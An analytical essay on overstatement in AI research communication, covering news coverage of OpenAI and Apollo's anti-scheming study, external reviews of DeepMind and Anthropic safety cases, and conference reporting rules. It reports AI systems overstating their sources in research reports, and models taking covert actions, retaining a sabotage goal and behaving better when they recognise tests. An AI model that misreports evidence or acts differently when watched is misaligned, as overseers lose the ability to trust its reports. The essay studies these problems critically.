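Newer systems still overstate their sources, though to very different degrees. Singha Roy and colleagues had seven of them write research reports with citations. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger than its sources. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions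 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

The true rates may be lower. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's warnings. The two also sometimes disagreed with each other. A moderate amount of error would still leave a large difference between the best and worst systems.

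One cause seems to be that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from search results. Giving the systems the full documents and telling them to match their claims to the evidence reduced the share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Either change alone did much less. Someone who wants an AI summary of a lab paper should therefore supply the whole paper and ask explicitly for its limits.

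The models may also credit earlier papers with more than they established. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked whether anyone had already studied each one. The models could search only earlier work. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as nearly answering the question, but in 34 of them the paper differed in several important ways. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions, so they could recognise most of the overstatements they made in ordinary answers.

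Forty questions from one conference are a small sample, and AI models did much of the labelling. Zyskind also used AI models in place of the researchers who would read the answers, so the study does not show how people would respond.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) had people check five AI-written papers line by line. The numbers were almost always right, and the remaining errors were claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the experiments covered. A team of AI agents that checked one another's work made as many errors per paper as a single agent, while producing about ninety times as much text. Only four of the papers allowed that comparison, which is too few to rank the systems. But if labs use AI to draft their papers, checking the numbers will probably not catch overly broad claims, the kind of overstatement that matters most here.

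### Two lab studies in the news

The title of OpenAI's September 2025 post, "Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models", gives equal weight to a danger and a remedy. Most headlines mentioned only the danger. TechCrunch ran *OpenAI’s research on AI models deliberately lying is wild* (2025), and Gulf News published Lacsina's *AI that lies?*, whose headline continues that chatbots "can deceive users". Datamation went further with *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025), whereas the summary under OpenAI's title mentions only "behaviors consistent with scheming in controlled tests".

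Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* also led with the discovery, but in a calmer tone. It explains that awareness of a test can suppress visible scheming without changing a model's aims.

The thirtyfold fall in covert actions got less coverage. A small site, LLMBase, put it in the line below the headline of *OpenAI Releases Anti-Scheming Research Results for AI Models* (2025). That line correctly mentions covert actions and controlled tests, but leaves out the possibility that the models behaved better because they recognised the tests.

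Futurism nearly reversed the result. According to the full headline of Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, OpenAI realised it was teaching the AI to deceive users "While Covering Its Tracks". The article presents this as a finding, but its evidence is a sentence in which OpenAI warned that training against scheming could have this effect. The measured rate of covert actions fell, as the article reports further down. The models' growing awareness of tests makes that fall harder to interpret, but it does not show that training made them better at deception.

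The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* was the most informative. Its headline is about a different finding, on the reliability of the models' written reasoning, but the key points at the top give both the fall from 13% to 0.4% and the problem of test awareness. They slightly overstate the caveat by suggesting that the improvement may reflect test behaviour "rather than genuine rule compliance". It could easily reflect both, and Apollo's chief executive thought that awareness explained the smaller part of the improvement.

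None of these seven headlines mentions the size of the reduction or the models' awareness of being tested, both of which OpenAI had disclosed. But OpenAI also wrote in the first paragraph of its post that it had "developed a method to reduce scheming", although it had measured covert actions. Some of the loose wording in the news was therefore already in OpenAI's post, much as in the press-release studies.

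One article overstated the result of Anthropic's April 2026 study, "Automated Alignment Researchers". The study's title states no result, but the article, published the same day, was titled *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026). The "4x" is the ratio of the agents' score, 0.97, to the humans' 0.23. The article calls these scores "success rates" of 97% and 23%, but they are shares of a performance gap. Its first sentence also extends the ratio to alignment research in general, which a single task cannot support.

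*Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site run by the OECD, described the 97% figure correctly. Its full title and its text both mention that the agents outperformed humans and that there is a risk of reward hacking. The text omits the trial on a production model, which produced no detectable gain.

Only The Decoder put that failure in its headline, which begins with Claude's win over the humans and ends "and then the results vanished in production". "Vanished" is slightly too strong, because the researchers tried only one method in production. But the headline is still more informative than the summary at the top of Anthropic's technical report, which omits that trial.

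## Who checks the wording: outside partners, reviewers and reporting rules

OpenAI called covert actions "scheming" in its own post before any journalist did. A research partner, an outside reviewer, a conference or a journal might catch wording like this. Each of these checks has worked in some cases, but the corrections often came months after publication, and most were to documents other than companion posts.

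### A partner with access to hidden reasoning

Apollo Research was well placed to check OpenAI's 2025 post because it had done much of the work. OpenAI says at the end of the post that it led most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. Apollo also built training environments, and the two teams shared their training and test data.

OpenAI normally keeps the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini hidden. Apollo needed it to tell deliberate deception from honest confusion and to count the models' remarks about being tested, so OpenAI gave Apollo access for the duration of the project but limited how fast it could retrieve the data. Outsiders can't repeat the count to check the thirtyfold reduction, and Apollo presumably needed OpenAI's permission to look at the reasoning again after the project ended. The two organisations did renew their partnership, and they then studied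 earlier versions of o3.

Apollo helped design the study it was judging, so it was not an independent checker. Different researchers built the training tasks and the tests, but they may have worked for the same organisation. Apollo also depends on OpenAI for access to future models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. There is no sign that it did so, and its account was the more critical of the two.

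Because Apollo published its own post, it could report what it thought important without having to persuade OpenAI to include it. The surviving sabotage goal, for example, is in Apollo's post but not in OpenAI's. But people who read only OpenAI's post missed this information and still saw the phrase "scheming propensity". OpenAI doesn't say whether Apollo could object to its wording, so Apollo may have accepted the phrase or never had a say.

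### A review of DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers who took no part in the research have less reason to be polite, but they may have to work from what the lab has published. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and its tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

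Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to about four months of full-time work for one person. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

In an appendix, the reviewers compare DeepMind's main claim with the rest of its paper. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, but the diagram that sets out the argument has a stronger claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram omits "almost certainly" and does not limit the claim to scheming, so someone who saw only the diagram might think DeepMind had also ruled out severe harm from people misusing the model. The reviewers understood the broader scope to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that human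 oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption does not explain why the diagram omits "almost certainly".

This overstatement is in the body of the paper, while the abstract is worded more carefully, so anyone who checked only the abstract would have missed it. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper has the opposite pattern.

Barrett and colleagues also judged how well the same evidence supported a narrow claim and a broad one. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment. They reached the same judgments about situational awareness. This method would work for alignment summaries too. For example, the same experiment gives much better support to "the student recovered most of the gap on language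 benchmarks" than to "weak supervisors can elicit most of a strong model's abilities."

The review has its own weak points. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment. They also dispute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but one of their two counterexamples doesn't meet their own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, less than half that threshold. The other example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, does qualify, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

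The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. It took three months, but many of the problems were apparent on the first reading once the team had pooled its notes. DeepMind could have had someone compare the abstract with the diagram in an afternoon.

### METR and the missing answer

METR reviews Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk, and has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence than Barrett's team saw of DeepMind's. Its clearest correction is to one sentence about a survey.

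In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model "meets the threshold as defined".

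METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the answers behind that sentence. Five of the 16 people first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

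METR found a bigger problem than the one missing answer in 16. The survey's lowest option was "<50% chance", so if every employee had privately put the chance at 45%, all 16 could have ticked that box and Anthropic could have written the same sentence. A 45% chance would hardly justify calling a risk very low. METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the survey appear to rule out slightly more than it did.

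METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. In March, it had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and similarly agreed with the conclusion but doubted several of the supporting claims. METR's reviewers rate the clarity of the evidence, the strength of the reasoning and their agreement with the claim separately. This helps readers because a lab can reach the right conclusion and still exaggerate how well it has supported it.

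METR expected Anthropic to correct both passages, so it published one review of the original report and one of the expected revision. The reviews came out in May, more than two months after the original sentence became public.

Another disputed phrase came from Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up of the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording is accurate for 1.97, much as "up to five times" was accurate for the invented lab's receipt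 training, but it made a source of risk look smaller, while the lab's phrase made a benefit look larger.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who checks the reviewer

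Anthropic also checks what METR publishes. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read the reviews of its February report before publication and could have vetoed them, but it removed nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes similar terms for a review that METR published in October. Anthropic again had a veto and removed nothing. METR made minor edits after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions.

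In May, METR had said it wanted to replace the veto arrangement with one that let labs redact only sensitive information. The terms it describes for its November work are closer to this, but Anthropic made far more use of redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered.

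The review with the deepest access is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. This still seems better than no review, since readers would otherwise have had only Anthropic's public account, but they now have to trust METR on some points where they would have had to trust Anthropic.

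These reviews also cover risk reports, in which a lab argues that its models are safe enough. They don't cover papers that present a new alignment method or the posts that accompany them.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences check research papers more routinely. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist whose first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors should include important assumptions and limitations alongside their claims, and the claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalise.

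A second item asks whether the paper discusses its limitations, such as testing only a few datasets or running the experiment only a few times. The organisers recognise that authors may fear giving reviewers a reason to reject the paper, but answer that the outcome could be worse if reviewers discovered an unacknowledged limitation themselves.

These rules are sensible, but authors assess their own papers. According to the guidelines, answering "No" to the question about claims "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", so almost anyone who wants to be accepted will answer "Yes". *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, answers "Yes" and, as justification, rewords the question as a statement that the claims accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. That may well be true, but the answer gives reviewers nothing to check.

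The wording leaves room for disagreement over OpenAI's weak-to-strong abstract. An author could honestly answer "Yes" because the abstract names all three settings and states that ordinary training falls well short. A strict reviewer could still answer "No" because it omits the poor result on reward modelling, which is surely an important limitation.

Another NeurIPS guideline would have been more useful for the 2025 post. It lets authors mention aspirational goals if they make clear that the paper doesn't attain them. The anti-scheming work aimed to reduce scheming, and the researchers measured a reduction in covert actions. But NeurIPS doesn't control what a lab puts on its website.

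There appears to be no published comparison of abstracts from before and after NeurIPS introduced the checklist, so nobody knows how much it helps. Oh's study of leaderboards found many fragile claims of superiority, and Oh is sceptical of rules without enforcement. Oh argues that conferences currently don't penalise claims that go beyond the evidence, and wants reviewers to ask whether a paper's language matches its statistics. Reviewers would then make that judgement instead of the author, who has more to gain from saying they match.

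### What medicine did about reporting

Medicine has had such rules for longer. CONSORT is a checklist that requires researchers to disclose how they ran a clinical trial, so that readers can judge whether to trust the reported effects. An extension, CONSORT for Abstracts, covers the summary. GRADE, another framework, rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, much as METR rates Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions.

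Oh credits CONSORT and GRADE with improving practice by requiring honest reports of existing experiments, but doesn't measure the improvement. CONSORT clearly didn't eliminate spin. Boutron and colleagues found a lot of it in trial reports published in December 2006, five years after a revision of the checklist.

Even a complete abstract can contain spin, because authors can report a nonsignificant primary outcome and still conclude that the treatment looks promising. But readers can see that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reported result.

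A rule for alignment abstracts could require a result for each setting the authors tested. The weak-to-strong abstract would then have included the 10% result for reward modelling. A rule that required only the main result would be easier to evade, because authors who hadn't named a primary outcome in advance could later present their best result as the main one.

### Incentives and sign-off at the labs

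Authors have reasons to resist such rules. Oh writes that pressure to publish rewards bold claims, which puts authors who hedge at a disadvantage. Reviewers also ask for comparisons with the best existing methods, however authors frame their claims. A researcher who writes a modest abstract therefore loses out if others don't do the same, which is why Oh thinks conferences have to set the rules.

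Labs also have an incentive to report strong results, because their posts help them recruit staff, reassure customers and influence regulators. This has probably affected some headlines, though none of the sources on the main cases documents a manager making a claim stronger.

Little is publicly known about how labs approve the wording of their research. The known procedures, such as DeepMind's tougher vetting and Anthropic's redactions to METR's work, mostly address whether a publication might reveal sensitive information or embarrass someone. Neither of these two would catch an overstated success, because it reveals nothing sensitive and embarrasses nobody at the time.

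Anthropic has one check that is closer to what is needed. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of the company's 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic released that review with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the February 2026 report, Anthropic shared an internal review with METR but didn't publish it, so the public can't tell whether Anthropic's own reviewers had noticed the problem with the survey. None of the three labs appears to have published a similar procedure for companion posts.

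### Would an accurate opening be too long?

A lab could reasonably answer that a post has to be short, and that a young field needs some optimism to attract researchers. OpenAI clearly had recruitment in mind in both posts. In 2023, Burns and colleagues announced $10 million in grants and released code to help others get started. In 2025, OpenAI announced a $500,000 contest for finding flaws in models and hoped its "early results" would encourage more work on scheming.

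The 2023 opening is a good test of the argument about length. In 30 words, Burns and colleagues claim that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", at close to GPT-3.5-level performance, and that this extends to hard problems the small model got wrong. They give neither the scope nor the main failure. Using only information from further down the same post, they could have written:

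> On language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and it solves some hard problems that the small model failed. The method still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data.

This has 33 words, three more than the original. A number would cost more, because readers first have to know what it is a share of: "Students there usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the two models." (The 10% comes from the paper and refers to ordinary training.)

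| Version | Words | Scope | Failure named | Failure quantified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 30 | No | No | No |
| Rewritten | 33 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewritten, with the extra sentence | 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the longest version adds only 18 words to a post of more than 700, so length is a poor excuse for keeping the original wording. The main loss in the rewrite is "most of GPT-4's capabilities", the most exciting and least accurate phrase in the original.

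The argument about optimism is more serious. Few people worked on supervising superhuman models in 2023, and a bold opening may have attracted some who would have ignored a modest one. Nobody has tested this on research blogs. But in the studies of health news, press releases with caveats did not appear to get less coverage, and the post on sparse autoencoders drew interest even with "Negative Results" in its title.

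The failure is also useful to people looking for a research project. The method didn't work on preference data, where it mattered most for training chatbots, so this was an obvious problem for a grant applicant to take on. An applicant who read only the opening might have spent the grant on language benchmarks, where the method already worked fairly well.

Burns and colleagues could have kept their optimism and still put a sentence about what didn't work before it. Right after the opening claim, they write that the result "opens up a new research direction". That was a fair hope in 2023, and the many later papers on weak-to-strong training have borne it out.
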